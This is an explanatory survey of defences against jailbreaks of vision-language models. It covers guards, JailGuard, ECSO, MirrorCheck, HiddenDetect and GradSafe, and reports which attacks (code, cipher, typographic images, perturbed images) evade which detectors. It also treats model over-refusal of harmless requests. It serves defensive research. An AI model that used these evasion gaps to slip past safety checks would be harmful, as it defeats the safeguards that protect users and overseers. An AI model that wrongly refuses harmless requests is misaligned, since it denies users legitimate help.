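Many guards accept only text. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang et al., July 2026) measured how this affects attacks that put the request in an image. It used two target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and five guards. Four were text-only: WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and ThinkGuard. The fifth, GuardReasoner-VL, can read images.

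There were eleven attacks. Five disguised 100 harmful requests as text, using set theory, formal logic, a classical language, a simple cipher or computer code. Six rendered them as text in an image and put a harmless placeholder in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a guard's fixed refusal appeared, which avoids crediting the guard with the target's own refusals. (*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies that mistake.)

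In the main comparison, the text-only guards blocked 0% of the rendered requests. Zhang and colleagues call such a guard blind, not weak, because it might recognise the request easily but never receives it. They then had the target model transcribe the image and gave the transcript to the guard, which raised blocking to between 67% and 90%. A more detailed run, in which WildGuard started at 9% instead of zero and reached 92%, gave the following changes in percentage points:

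| Guard | Extra attacks blocked | Extra harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads images) | +17 | +28 |

GuardReasoner-VL gained least, as one would expect if the other four guards had mainly lacked access to the text. The increase in blocked harmless inputs varied far more between guards than the increase in blocked attacks. Out of every hundred of each, Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 more attacks and 9 more harmless inputs, while Qwen3Guard blocked 80 more attacks and 70 more harmless inputs. Both guards received the same kind of transcript, so the difference comes mostly from how readily each one flags text that sounds dangerous.

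Those harmless inputs came from OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse wrongly. Without a guard, Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of them and InternVL3 refused 59.8%. The table is useful for comparing guards, but ordinary users would see far fewer false alarms than it shows.

The target model does the transcribing, so the combined defence, like MirrorCheck, is model-dependent but not alignment-dependent. An operator could keep it model-independent by using a separate transcription model.

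WildGuard blocked 92% of attacks when it read the raw transcript, but only 42% when it read the target model's paraphrase. Asking the target to work out the plain meaning of the disguised request, a step called decoding, recovered 27 of the 50 lost percentage points. The transcript kept 79.6% of the words that carried the request's content, compared with 39.6% for the decoded version and 25.0% for the paraphrase.

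### Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds

Most evaluations report the average success rate of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this understates the danger, because a real attacker can try several disguises and needs only one to work. Their best-of-suite measure counts a request as broken if at least one of the eleven attacks succeeds:

best-of-suite rate = (1/|B|) Σ max s(a, b)

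Here B is the set of requests, and s(a, b) is 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request b and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum is over all attacks, and the sum is over all requests.

Suppose there are three requests and three attacks, and each attack breaks a different request. Each attack succeeds on one request in three, so the average success rate is 33%. The best-of-suite rate, which counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds, is 100%.

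The gap was almost as large in practice. Without a guard, the suite succeeded on 89% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL and 94% of those to InternVL3. With the best single guard, Llama Guard 3 for both models, it still succeeded on 66% and 82%. Individual attacks averaged success rates of only 17–20%.

The average success rate and the best-of-suite rate can move in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth is a defence that paraphrases a request several times and takes a vote. Raising the setting that controls how much it changes the text lowered the average success rate from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the best-of-suite rate from 81% to 83%.

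The measure assumes a persistent attacker who can make eleven attempts at every request without being stopped. Adding attacks can raise the rate but never lower it, so a 66% rate from eleven attacks isn't comparable with a rate from three. The measure is good for checking whether a defence leaves any tested route open, but it poorly estimates how often a casual attempt succeeds.

### The trade-off among the tested configurations

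Transcribing and decoding stopped some attacks but not others. A text-only guard receives the full content of a code attack, yet the guards blocked only 43.4% of harmful requests written as code, compared with 97.4% of the same requests written plainly. The exception was Llama Guard 3, which blocked 94% in both forms but also flagged 61% of harmless requests written as code. It performed worse when the code was decoded into prose, since the prose no longer contained what it had detected.

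Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which the guard screens the text as it was before decoding. These are the results for two guards in front of Qwen2.5-VL. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the whole system refused.

| Guard and configuration | Requests broken by any attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
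| WildGuard, with transcription and decoding | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard, with the second check as well | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, with transcription and decoding | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, with the second check as well | 49% | 35.5% |

None of the thirty combinations of five guards, two targets and three configurations brought the best-of-suite rate down to 40%, whatever the level of over-refusal. The lowest rate was WildGuard's 43%. Llama Guard 3 offers the better trade-off in this table, adding about ten points of over-refusal compared with no guard, but it still leaves half of the requests open to at least one attack.

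This result applies only to the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested. In further experiments, they lowered the rate to 30% by adding SemanticSmooth to one configuration, with 84% over-refusal, and to 28% by rewording the decoding instruction, with 78.5% over-refusal. Neither change met both conditions, but they show that 43% was not the lowest achievable rate. Both targets were small open models, and each rate was measured on 100 requests, with a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points.

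The code attack strongly affects the conclusions about individual steps. With all eleven attacks included, transcription and decoding gave no statistically reliable improvement for any of the ten pairs of guard and target. Without the code attack, nine of the ten pairs improved reliably. An operator with another way to stop code attacks would have good reason to value transcription more highly than the overall result suggests.

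The study also left out perturbed images, because they contain no readable request to transcribe. A text guard may still catch an openly harmful prompt that accompanies such an image. All five guards screened only the input. A guard on the output might stop some of the attacks that got through, because the target model's harmful answer may be in plain language even when the request was not.

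## How does a detector use the model's own answers?

JailGuard, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, measures how much the target model's answers to altered copies of an input differ. Unlike a guard that screens a single output for harm, it doesn't judge whether the answers are harmful. ECSO and MirrorCheck also need the target's answers but use them in other ways.

### How JailGuard compares answers

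JailGuard assumes that attacks are fragile because of how attackers build them. A perturbed image relies on a precise pattern of pixels, and a jailbreak template relies on its wording, so small changes can break either. By contrast, slightly blurring an ordinary photograph of a dog should not much change the model's answer to a question about it.

The 2025 journal version of the method has six steps:

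1. Make N altered copies of the input, eight by default. For each copy of an image, JailGuard picks one change at random: rotation (34% of the time), blurring (45%) or a reduction in the number of colour levels (21%).
2. Send every copy to the target model and collect the answers.
3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, then compute the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. The results form an N × N matrix.
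4. Divide each row of the matrix by its sum. Row i becomes a distribution Qᵢ, a list of shares that add up to 1 and show how closely answer i resembles each answer in the set.
5. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every pair of distributions. This measures how far one distribution departs from another, and it is 0 when they are identical.
6. Flag the input if any divergence reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

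The divergence between answers i and j is

D(i, j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · ln(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

JailGuard alters a text prompt by inserting punctuation, translating the prompt into a random language and back, or inserting a filler string. It puts the filler mainly in sentences full of frequently repeated words, because jailbreak templates tend to repeat the names and rules of a role-play.

A separate rule covers refusals. If every answer contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", JailGuard flags the input whatever the divergences are.

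JailGuard looks for the largest disagreement among the model's answers, so one odd answer can be enough to flag an input. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence for text, also alters the prompt but takes a majority vote over the answers. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, only one of SmoothLLM's eight altered prompts led to a refusal, so the attack got through.

### A worked example with three answers

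As an invented example, suppose JailGuard makes only three copies of an attack. The target refuses the first two and complies with the third. The similarity is 0.9 between the two refusals and 0.2 between each refusal and the compliant answer.

| Answer | Similarity to answers 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refusal) | 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.476, 0.429, 0.095 |
| 2 (refusal) | 0.9, 1, 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.429, 0.476, 0.095 |
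| 3 (compliant) | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 1.4 | 0.143, 0.143, 0.714 |

The divergence of answer 1 from answer 3 is

0.476 × ln(0.476 / 0.143) + 0.429 × ln(0.429 / 0.143) + 0.095 × ln(0.095 / 0.714) ≈ 0.85

The measure isn't symmetric, and computing it in the other direction gives about 1.11. Both values are far above the image threshold of 0.025, so JailGuard flags the input.

The divergence between the two refusals is only about 0.005. If all three answers had been refusals this similar, the divergence test would have let the input through, so JailGuard needs the separate refusal rule.

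Much smaller differences would also reach the threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, the third answer's similarity to the refusals would only have to fall to about 0.77. Two harmless answers can easily differ that much. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for names for a Telegram group, which triggers a false alarm because the model produces a new list each time.

### Why detection depends on refusals

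Take an openly harmful request accompanied by a perturbed image. What JailGuard can detect depends on how the target responds to the altered copies.

If the target refuses every copy, the refusal rule flags the input. This can happen even when the original attack would have worked, because every alteration may have broken it. If the target refuses some copies and complies with others, the answers differ sharply and the divergence test flags the input. But if the target complies with every copy in similar terms, neither check flags the input. JailGuard then lets the original through, and the target probably complies with that too.

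A simple model shows how quickly detection falls as refusals become rarer. Suppose the target refuses each altered copy with probability r, independently of the others. Suppose also that any mixture of refusals and compliant answers exceeds the threshold, while compliant answers alone never do. JailGuard then detects the attack whenever the target refuses at least one of the eight copies:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − r)⁸

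| Chance that the target refuses a copy | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 94% |

Real refusals aren't independent, because a target that refuses one copy of an attack is more likely to refuse the others. For the same average refusal rate, actual detection would therefore probably be lower than in the table. The simplified model still shows why JailGuard can work when the target doesn't refuse often, and why it fails when the target almost never refuses. Xu and colleagues also concluded that JailGuard relies on the target's safety alignment, after its detection rate varied widely across five targets.

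The same calculation applies to harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the target wrongly refuses such a request 5% of the time, JailGuard would flag it about 34% of the time. JailGuard can therefore wrongly flag harmless requests more often than an overcautious target wrongly refuses them. Zhang and colleagues name harmless prompts that seem toxic as one source of false alarms.

JailGuard excludes models with no safety alignment from its scope, on the grounds that an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse one. But many models have some alignment and still don't refuse reliably, and for them the detector may be weakest where the operator most needs it.

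The target model's general ability also matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that a much weaker model, such as GPT-2, may give erratic answers to complex prompts and cause many false alarms. In a test on 100 attacks, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 to answer the altered copies improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the type of alteration. But the attacks came from a set chosen for its success against GPT-3.5, so GPT-4o may simply have refused more of them.

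Answers can also diverge without any refusal. If blurring makes the lettering in a typographic image unreadable, the target model may answer a different question. Prompt injection, which Zhang and colleagues call hijacking, adds an instruction that diverts a model from its assigned task. When an alteration breaks that instruction, the model may return to its original task, and the change in its answer reveals the attack.

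A test by Fares and colleagues supports this distinction. They adapted JailGuard to detect images that make a model give a wrong description, an attack that doesn't involve refusals. Its accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.89 across seven targets. JailGuard therefore depends most on alignment when the altered copies of a jailbreak still convey the harmful request.

### What JailGuard's own tests found

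Zhang and colleagues tested text attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and image attacks on MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model. JailGuard classified 86.14% of the text inputs and 82.90% of the image inputs correctly.

The image set contained 400 attacks (200 perturbed images and 200 typographic images) and 600 harmless inputs. The published precision and recall imply that JailGuard flagged 353 of the attacks, or 88%, and 124 of the harmless inputs, or 21%. On text, it caught 86% of attacks and flagged 14% of harmless inputs. If ordinary requests resembled those in the test, an operator who refused every flagged input would turn away about one in five harmless image requests.

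Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the dataset, then reported results on all of it, so accuracy on new inputs may be lower. Half of the text attacks were prompt injections, so the 86.14% accuracy doesn't measure jailbreak detection alone.

The JailGuard paper warns that the detector's settings are specific to a model and advises operators to tune the alterations and their probabilities for their own system. CIDER's threshold stays the same when an operator replaces the target model, but JailGuard may need recalibrating, and even a well-chosen threshold can't recover a signal that the new target doesn't produce.

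Making more copies raises the detection rate but can also cause more false alarms. On a sample of 200 image inputs, JailGuard caught 60% of attacks with two copies and all of them with 32. But accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell, because each extra copy of a harmless input was another chance for an unusual answer. For example, most answers to a harmless question about whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole used nearly the same sentence, but one with the same meaning and different wording produced a divergence of 0.11, more than five times the text threshold.

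Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how JailGuard chooses which sentences to disrupt. The attackers added harmless text full of repeated words to draw the alterations away from the jailbreak. Detection fell by at most six percentage points, from 90% to 84%. A harder test would use an image optimised to keep working after rotation, blurring and colour reduction. If it succeeded, even a target that normally refuses harmful requests would comply with every copy, so JailGuard would find no difference between the answers.

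### How ECSO uses the target as its own judge

ECSO, the method of Gou and colleagues, has the target judge its own first answer. The full procedure calls the target, F, up to four times:

first answer = F(image, request)

verdict = F(image, request and first answer, "is this harmful?")

caption = F(image, instruction to describe what matters for the request)

final answer = F(no image, request and caption)

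The system makes the last two calls only if the verdict is "yes". Otherwise, the user receives the first answer.

One of Gou and colleagues' examples resembles the earlier image about a bank account. The picture contains the words "hack into someone's bank account", and the target first answers by listing steps. It classifies this answer as harmful when asked about it, then produces a caption that reports the phrase in the image. In the last call, the target receives the caption without the picture and refuses to give hacking instructions.

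ECSO therefore needs the target model to recognise harm in a finished answer and to refuse a harmful request written as text. A model can still recognise harm when images suppress its refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with most harmful requests when a harmless picture accompanied them, yet it classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95% accuracy. If the model complied consistently, JailGuard might miss many of those requests, but ECSO could still catch them.

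Across five models, accuracy at this classification ranged from 86.9% to 96.6%. Harm is easier to recognise in an answer than in a request. Accuracy fell to 75.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 86.9% to 61.3% for InternLM-XComposer, when they judged the image and request instead. Zhang and colleagues' comparison therefore probably understates what ECSO can do when it judges answers, because they applied its detector to inputs, where it caught only 34% of image attacks.

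The classification test was fairly easy, though. Its 500 unsafe answers came from attack benchmarks, while its 500 safe ones came from LLaVA's general training data. A model could do well by telling dangerous subjects from ordinary ones, even if it couldn't tell a harmful answer from a careful one on the same subject. LLaVA-1.5-7B also wrote all 1,000 answers, so the other four models were judging answers they hadn't written.

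The second ability, refusing text, determines what happens after the verdict. Gou and colleagues tested how much this ability matters by putting the image back into the final call alongside the caption. On harmful requests paired with harmless images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. The drop was larger when the harmful content was in the image. The protection therefore depends on removing the image as well as on captioning it.

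They also replaced the language model in the final call with its version from before image training. For InternLM-XComposer, the share of harmless answers rose from 81.6% to 89.0% on the same kind of request. For three other models, the gains were under two points. This fits the idea that ECSO draws on refusals learned from text, which training on images can weaken.

ECSO has little to restore where those refusals are missing. In five areas of MM-SafetyBench (political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice), all the models gave safe answers to fewer than 15% of requests on average, even without images. The benchmark's safety standard is unusual here because it requires political neutrality and a disclaimer with professional advice. Still, Gou and colleagues expected no improvement from ECSO in these areas and left them out of their main results.

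An operator could remove this dependence by returning a fixed refusal whenever the verdict is "yes". ECSO would then rely on the target's ability to recognise harm, not on its tendency to refuse harmful text. However, every false alarm would become a refusal, whereas the original procedure still answers a wrongly flagged request using the caption. Gou and colleagues found that ECSO wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of questions on three ordinary benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a fixed refusal lowered the score on one of them, MME, from 1,865 to 1,847.

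In *DAVSP*, a second research team (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found a large benefit from ECSO. When they tested it on LLaVA-1.5-13B with FigStep's typographic images, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 43.0% to 80.8%. Nearly one attack in five still succeeded, even though the lettering in these images should be easy to caption. The model may have misjudged its first answer, written a poor caption or failed to refuse the caption, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

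### Why MirrorCheck doesn't need refusals

MirrorCheck compares an image with a picture redrawn from the target's description of it. If t is the description, G the image generator and E an encoder, MirrorCheck flags the original when

cos(E(original image), E(G(t))) < τ

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the target model describes a bus. The generator draws a bus from that description. MirrorCheck flags the photograph because its embedding is far from that of the generated image.

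Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on this kind of attack, which makes a model misdescribe or misclassify an image, but not on jailbreaks. Detection varied greatly with the target model. Against one attack, the basic version scored 0.96 with UniDiffuser and 0.66 with MiniGPT-4. Guessing would score 0.5 in a test with equal numbers of clean and altered images.

The similarity scores explain much of the difference. In one configuration of a randomised version, when UniDiffuser wrote the descriptions, the average similarity between images and their reconstructions was 0.665 for clean images and 0.424 for altered ones. With MiniGPT-4, the averages were 0.578 and 0.489, which left a much smaller gap in which to set a threshold.

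The randomised version picks its image generator and encoders at random for each input and adds slight noise to the encoders' parameters. Fares and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew every component and optimised the image to fool the target and the detector together. Detection accuracy was above 98% with ten encoders and 71% with one encoder and the strongest noise. The experiment used only ten pairs of images and target descriptions, so it is limited evidence of robustness.

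This attacker also had to meet two conflicting requirements that a jailbreaker may not face. The image had to make the target give a false description, yet still resemble a picture generated from that description. A jailbreak image only has to make the target comply with a harmful request, and if the target still describes the image accurately, MirrorCheck will not flag it.

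## How does a detector read refusal signals inside the model?

HiddenDetect, by Jiang and colleagues, checks the model's hidden states layer by layer for signs of refusal before the model writes its first word. These signs can appear even when the model goes on to comply, and JailGuard misses them because it compares only finished answers. GradSafe, an earlier detector for text models, forces the model to answer "Sure" and examines the resulting gradients.

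### How HiddenDetect computes a score

To choose its next word, a language model multiplies its last hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of one. The same multiplication also works on earlier hidden states and shows roughly which words the model favours at that layer. HiddenDetect uses it to measure how far each layer leans towards refusal:

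1. Collect refusal words. Jiang and colleagues gave the model harmful requests with images, such as a picture of a weapon and a question about assembling it, and took the commonest refusal words from its answers. They then added any refusal-related words among the five top-scoring tokens at each layer, and repeated this until few new ones appeared.
2. Build a refusal vector, r, with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 for a collected word and 0 for any other.
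3. Take the last token's hidden state at each layer and multiply it by the unembedding matrix.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the result and r.
5. Choose the layers where this similarity best separates a few unsafe examples from a few safe ones.
6. Add up the similarities over those layers, and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

An operator carries out steps 1, 2 and 5 once for each target model and the rest for every input. In symbols, with hₗ as the result of step 3 at layer l:

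Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖)

F′ₗ = average Fₗ of the unsafe examples − average Fₗ of the safe examples

HiddenDetect finds the first and last layers, s and e, at which F′ₗ is larger than it is at the model's final layer. It uses every layer from s to e:

score = Σ (Fₗ + Fₗ₊₁) / 2, for l from s to e − 1

This is almost a plain sum, except that the two end layers count half.

The published word list has 20 tokens. Some express regret or refusal, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "shouldn". Others describe harm, such as "criminal", "illegal" and "deadly". A high score could therefore mean that the model is about to refuse, or only that the input has triggered words about crime.

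### A worked example

Suppose the whole vocabulary is "sorry", "illegal", "cake", "the" and "step", and the first two are refusal words. Then r = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). If a harmful request gives the scores (3, 2, 0, 1, 2) at some layer, the similarity is

F = (3 + 2) / (√18 × √2) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

A request for a cake recipe might produce (1, 0, 4, 1, 0), which gives a similarity of 1/6, or about 0.17. Real values are far smaller because r marks only 20 tokens in a vocabulary of many thousands. The values in Jiang and colleagues' diagram go no higher than 0.020.

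The next table uses invented values of that size for a model with six layers.

| Layer | Unsafe examples | Safe examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The difference at the final layer is 0.004, and the differences at layers 3 to 5 are larger. A new harmful request with similarities of 0.010, 0.016 and 0.014 at those layers scores 0.013 + 0.015 = 0.028. A harmless request with similarities of 0.005, 0.006 and 0.006 scores 0.0115. A threshold of 0.020 would separate the two requests.

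### Which layers matter

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the detector used layers 16 to 29 of 32. The gap in refusal scores between unsafe and safe inputs grew through the middle of the network and shrank towards the end. At the final layer, many malicious inputs had lower refusal scores than harmless ones, so a detector that used only this layer would do badly.

The choice of layers matters most for typographic images. On FigStep's images, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502, about chance, with the chosen layers left out. On MM-SafetyBench, the corresponding figures were 0.977, 0.960 and 0.750.

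Jiang and colleagues used only six unsafe and six safe examples to choose the layers. Several unsafe examples closely resemble the test attacks. One is a prompt to fill in an empty numbered list under a heading about illegal surveillance, which is the format FigStep uses. HiddenDetect needs no training in the usual sense, but the chosen layers may work better on the tested attacks than on new ones.

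### Refusal signals that come late

Jiang and colleagues also used the layer scores to study why image jailbreaks work. They compared direct harmful requests with indirect jailbreak versions, each with and without an AI-generated image. Direct requests produced a strong refusal signal across the layers, while jailbreaks produced a weaker signal that peaked later, especially with a generated image.

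A late signal makes detection harder. Suppose an attack on the six-layer model has similarities of 0.004, 0.008 and 0.013 at layers 3 to 5. By layer 5 its signal is almost as strong as the detected request's, but its score is only 0.0165, below the threshold.

The later the signal peaked, the more often attacks succeeded. Jiang and colleagues call this correlation strong, though their text gives no coefficient. They argue that the model must first combine the image with the text and work out what the user is asking for, which leaves fewer layers in which a refusal can develop.

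The evidence for this explanation is correlational. A request that is hard to decipher might both delay the signal and make refusal less likely, even if the delay itself has no effect on refusal. The comparison also suggests that images alone do not cause the problem, because direct requests with a matching picture still produced a strong signal. Indirect wording seems to matter at least as much as images.

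In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues intervened on the model by multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 and then by 1.2. The number of harmless requests with alarming words that the model refused rose from 33 to 47 and then 49. This shows that strengthening these layers can increase refusals, but the experiment didn't change when the signal appeared or measure whether attacks succeeded.

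A later experiment makes the role of timing less clear. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that suppressing refusal at a late layer reduced the model's refusals to answer much more than suppressing it at an early layer. If late layers have the most influence, a signal that peaks there could still lead to a refusal. In that case, how weak the signal is in jailbreaks may matter more than how late it peaks.

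*The Safety Reminder* (2025) measured a different kind of delay. It examined the written answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B to image jailbreaks and found that signs of refusal emerged gradually as the answers grew longer. This delay occurs across the words of an answer rather than across the model's layers, so it supports the layer finding only indirectly.

Some results suggest that models distinguish harmful inputs in their early layers. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained classifiers that separated safe from unsafe image inputs with over 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with about the tenth in text models. Their unsafe inputs were openly harmful requests with matching pictures, not jailbreaks, and the classifiers could use any difference between the two groups. A model could therefore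 represent a topic as harmful early and develop refusal words much later, if at all. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) reports a similar gap, with harmful and harmless inputs separating at around layer 15 but the model's answers often not reflecting the difference.

### How well HiddenDetect works on LLaVA

Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on LLaVA-1.6-7B with four datasets:

| Dataset | Attacks | Harmless inputs | AUROC |
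|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 unsafe text prompts | 250 safe prompts that models may wrongly refuse | 0.868 |
| FigTxt | Text instructions from FigStep | 300 questions, half of them in FigStep's step-by-step format | 0.976 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Typographic images, generated images, both together, and text | MM-Vet, general questions about images | 0.997 |
| FigImg | FigStep's typographic images with their prompts | MM-Vet | 0.846 |

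The near-perfect score on MM-SafetyBench is possible even though generated images delayed the refusal signal most, because AUROC also depends on the harmless inputs. A weak signal on harmful inputs is enough if the harmless ones have an even weaker signal, and MM-Vet's everyday questions give a model little reason to refuse. XSTest is a stricter test in this respect because its safe prompts can sound dangerous.

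Hua and colleagues showed that attacks can be easy to distinguish from MM-Vet's harmless examples. A simple measure of how unusual an input's hidden states were, fitted only to harmless MM-Vet examples, reached an AUROC of 0.994 across three attack collections. On the broader test they also used for the repaired JailDAM, HiddenDetect's AUROC with LLaVA-1.6-7B was 0.901. At the threshold used, it caught 80% of attacks and flagged 17% of harmless inputs.

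Nian and colleagues measured much lower scores for HiddenDetect than Jiang and colleagues originally reported. Using the same LLaVA model and harmless inputs from MM-Vet, they obtained 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench, compared with the original 0.997, and 0.577 on FigStep's typographic images, compared with 0.846. Differences in the attack samples or implementation probably explain the lower scores. Until someone identifies the cause, the original FigStep score is weak evidence that HiddenDetect can detect attacks that use typographic images.

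### How GradSafe compares gradients

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) compute the gradient that would make the answer "Sure" more likely, but do not use it to update the model. They reason that making "Sure" more likely for an unsafe prompt works against the model's safety training, so unsafe prompts should produce similar gradients in the parameters responsible for refusals, while harmless prompts should not.

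To find those parameters, Xie and colleagues used two unsafe prompts and two safe ones, such as a request for a cake recipe. They paired each prompt with "Sure", computed the gradients for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and split every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gave about 2.5 million slices. For each slice, they averaged the two unsafe gradients to make a reference, then measured how similar each prompt's gradient was to that reference.

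GradSafe keeps a slice if the average similarity of the unsafe prompts exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1. Suppose the unsafe and safe averages are 0.9 and 0.5 for one slice, and 0.8 and −0.4 for another. The gaps are 0.4 and 1.2, so GradSafe keeps only the second slice. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, a slice can qualify only if its safe average is negative, which means the safe gradients point partly in the opposite direction. About 200,000 slices passed this test.

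For a new prompt x, the score is the average similarity over the slices kept:

gⱼ(x) = gradient of −log p("Sure" | x) for slice j

score(x) = average over j of cos(gⱼ(x), uⱼ)

Here uⱼ is the unsafe reference for slice j. GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25. For example, a prompt with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 on two slices scores 0.5 and is flagged, while one with 0.1 and −0.3 scores −0.1 and passes.

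The forced answer can also be a refusal. Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on XSTest using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where a random detector would score about 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.936 with "Sure", 0.914 with "I'm sorry" and 0.687 with the neutral "I". The useful gradients seem to come from answers that clearly accept or reject the request.

The choice of unsafe reference prompts affects the results. With two prompts drawn at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC averaged 0.911 and varied noticeably between draws. Using all ten raised it to 0.932. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing the reference data of detectors like this can make them better at detecting one family of attacks but worse at detecting others. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), GradSafe worked well when the harmless dialogues were synthetic but much less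 well when they were real, and its thresholds did not carry over.

Xie and colleagues tested only text, but others have since applied GradSafe to vision-language models. In Jiang and colleagues' test on LLaVA, its AUROC ranged from 0.714 on XSTest to 0.889 on MM-SafetyBench, below HiddenDetect on all four datasets. Liang and colleagues' test on a LLaVA model shows that neither detector is consistently better:

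| Attack | How it works | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | Manipulated prompt | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| JOOD | Manipulated prompt | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| HADES | Manipulated prompt | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| VAJM | Perturbed image | 0.993 | 0.768 |
| UMK | Perturbed image | 0.931 | 0.056 |

An AUROC of 0.056 means that GradSafe almost always gave UMK attacks lower scores than harmless inputs. Both detectors used the same target model with the same safety training, so weak alignment can't explain why only one caught the attack. Detection also depends on how the detector measures the refusal signal.

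### What would they find in a model never trained to refuse?

HiddenDetect and GradSafe are alignment-dependent by design, because both assume that the model has learned to refuse some requests. HiddenDetect uses words from the target model's own refusals and the layers where those words become prominent. GradSafe looks for parameters that hinder compliance with unsafe prompts. Their advantage over JailGuard is that neither needs the model to refuse the attack itself.

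Xie and colleagues tested this assumption for GradSafe. On XSTest, its AUPRC was 0.936 with Llama-2's chat version and 0.574 with the pretrained version, which had no safety alignment. The second figure is not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing, and they conclude that GradSafe no longer works on such a model. However, the chat version had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which may explain part of its advantage. A cleaner test would use a model that was trained to follow instructions but was not trained to refuse.

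A model that never refuses would supply no refusal words for HiddenDetect, so an operator would have to borrow a list from another model. How well HiddenDetect would then work has to be inferred, and the closest evidence comes from text models. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) converted the hidden states of Llama-2-7B into words, as HiddenDetect does. In the chat version, harmful requests produced negative or apologetic words from about layer 16. In the pretrained version, the middle layers produced formatting words such as "answer" for both harmful and harmless requests, so HiddenDetect would probably find little difference between them.

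A detector may still work on a weakly aligned model. Zhou and colleagues measured how consistently the middle layers of seven chat models produced the same words for different harmful requests. Models with lower consistency tended to be easier to jailbreak, with a correlation of −0.81. Vicuna-7B had the lowest consistency, yet HiddenDetect got its best results on a LLaVA model built from a version of Vicuna-7B. The detector adds up small similarities over many layers and words, so it can use a refusal signal that rarely ranks at the top of the model's predicted words.

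Two facts make the inference less certain. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that harmful prompts move pretrained models' hidden states along the same refusal direction as in their chat versions, even though the pretrained models don't refuse. That direction may not correspond to words like "sorry" before safety training, so HiddenDetect could still miss it. The detector's list also includes "criminal" and "illegal", which a model might associate with a request about crime without being inclined to refuse it. Scoring a pretrained model and its chat version first with only the words of regret, then with only the words for harm, would show how much of HiddenDetect's signal depends on alignment.

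## Does the internal signal come from safety alignment or from general understanding?

The signal HiddenDetect uses could come from the tendency to refuse that the model learned during safety alignment, or from a general understanding of harmful topics that it could have learned from ordinary text in pretraining. The detector is alignment-dependent only in the first case. In the second, it would still need the target model's hidden states, but it should also work on a model that never learned to refuse.

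A third possibility is that any classifier trained on hidden states has learned how the harmful prompts in its training data are typically worded. Such a detector wouldn't depend on alignment either, but it would fail if an attacker reworded the request.

### How Representational Contrastive Scoring works

Hua and colleagues, who repaired JailDAM, also designed Representational Contrastive Scoring, a detector that uses the target model's hidden states and needs no list of refusal words. To choose which layer to use, they first ran pairs of nearly identical prompts through the model, such as a question about sniping the best deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. For each layer, they measured how far apart the harmless and malicious prompts lay and how tightly each group clustered. The middle layers separated the groups best, and in LLaVA-1.6-7B the top three were layers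 14 to 16 of 32.

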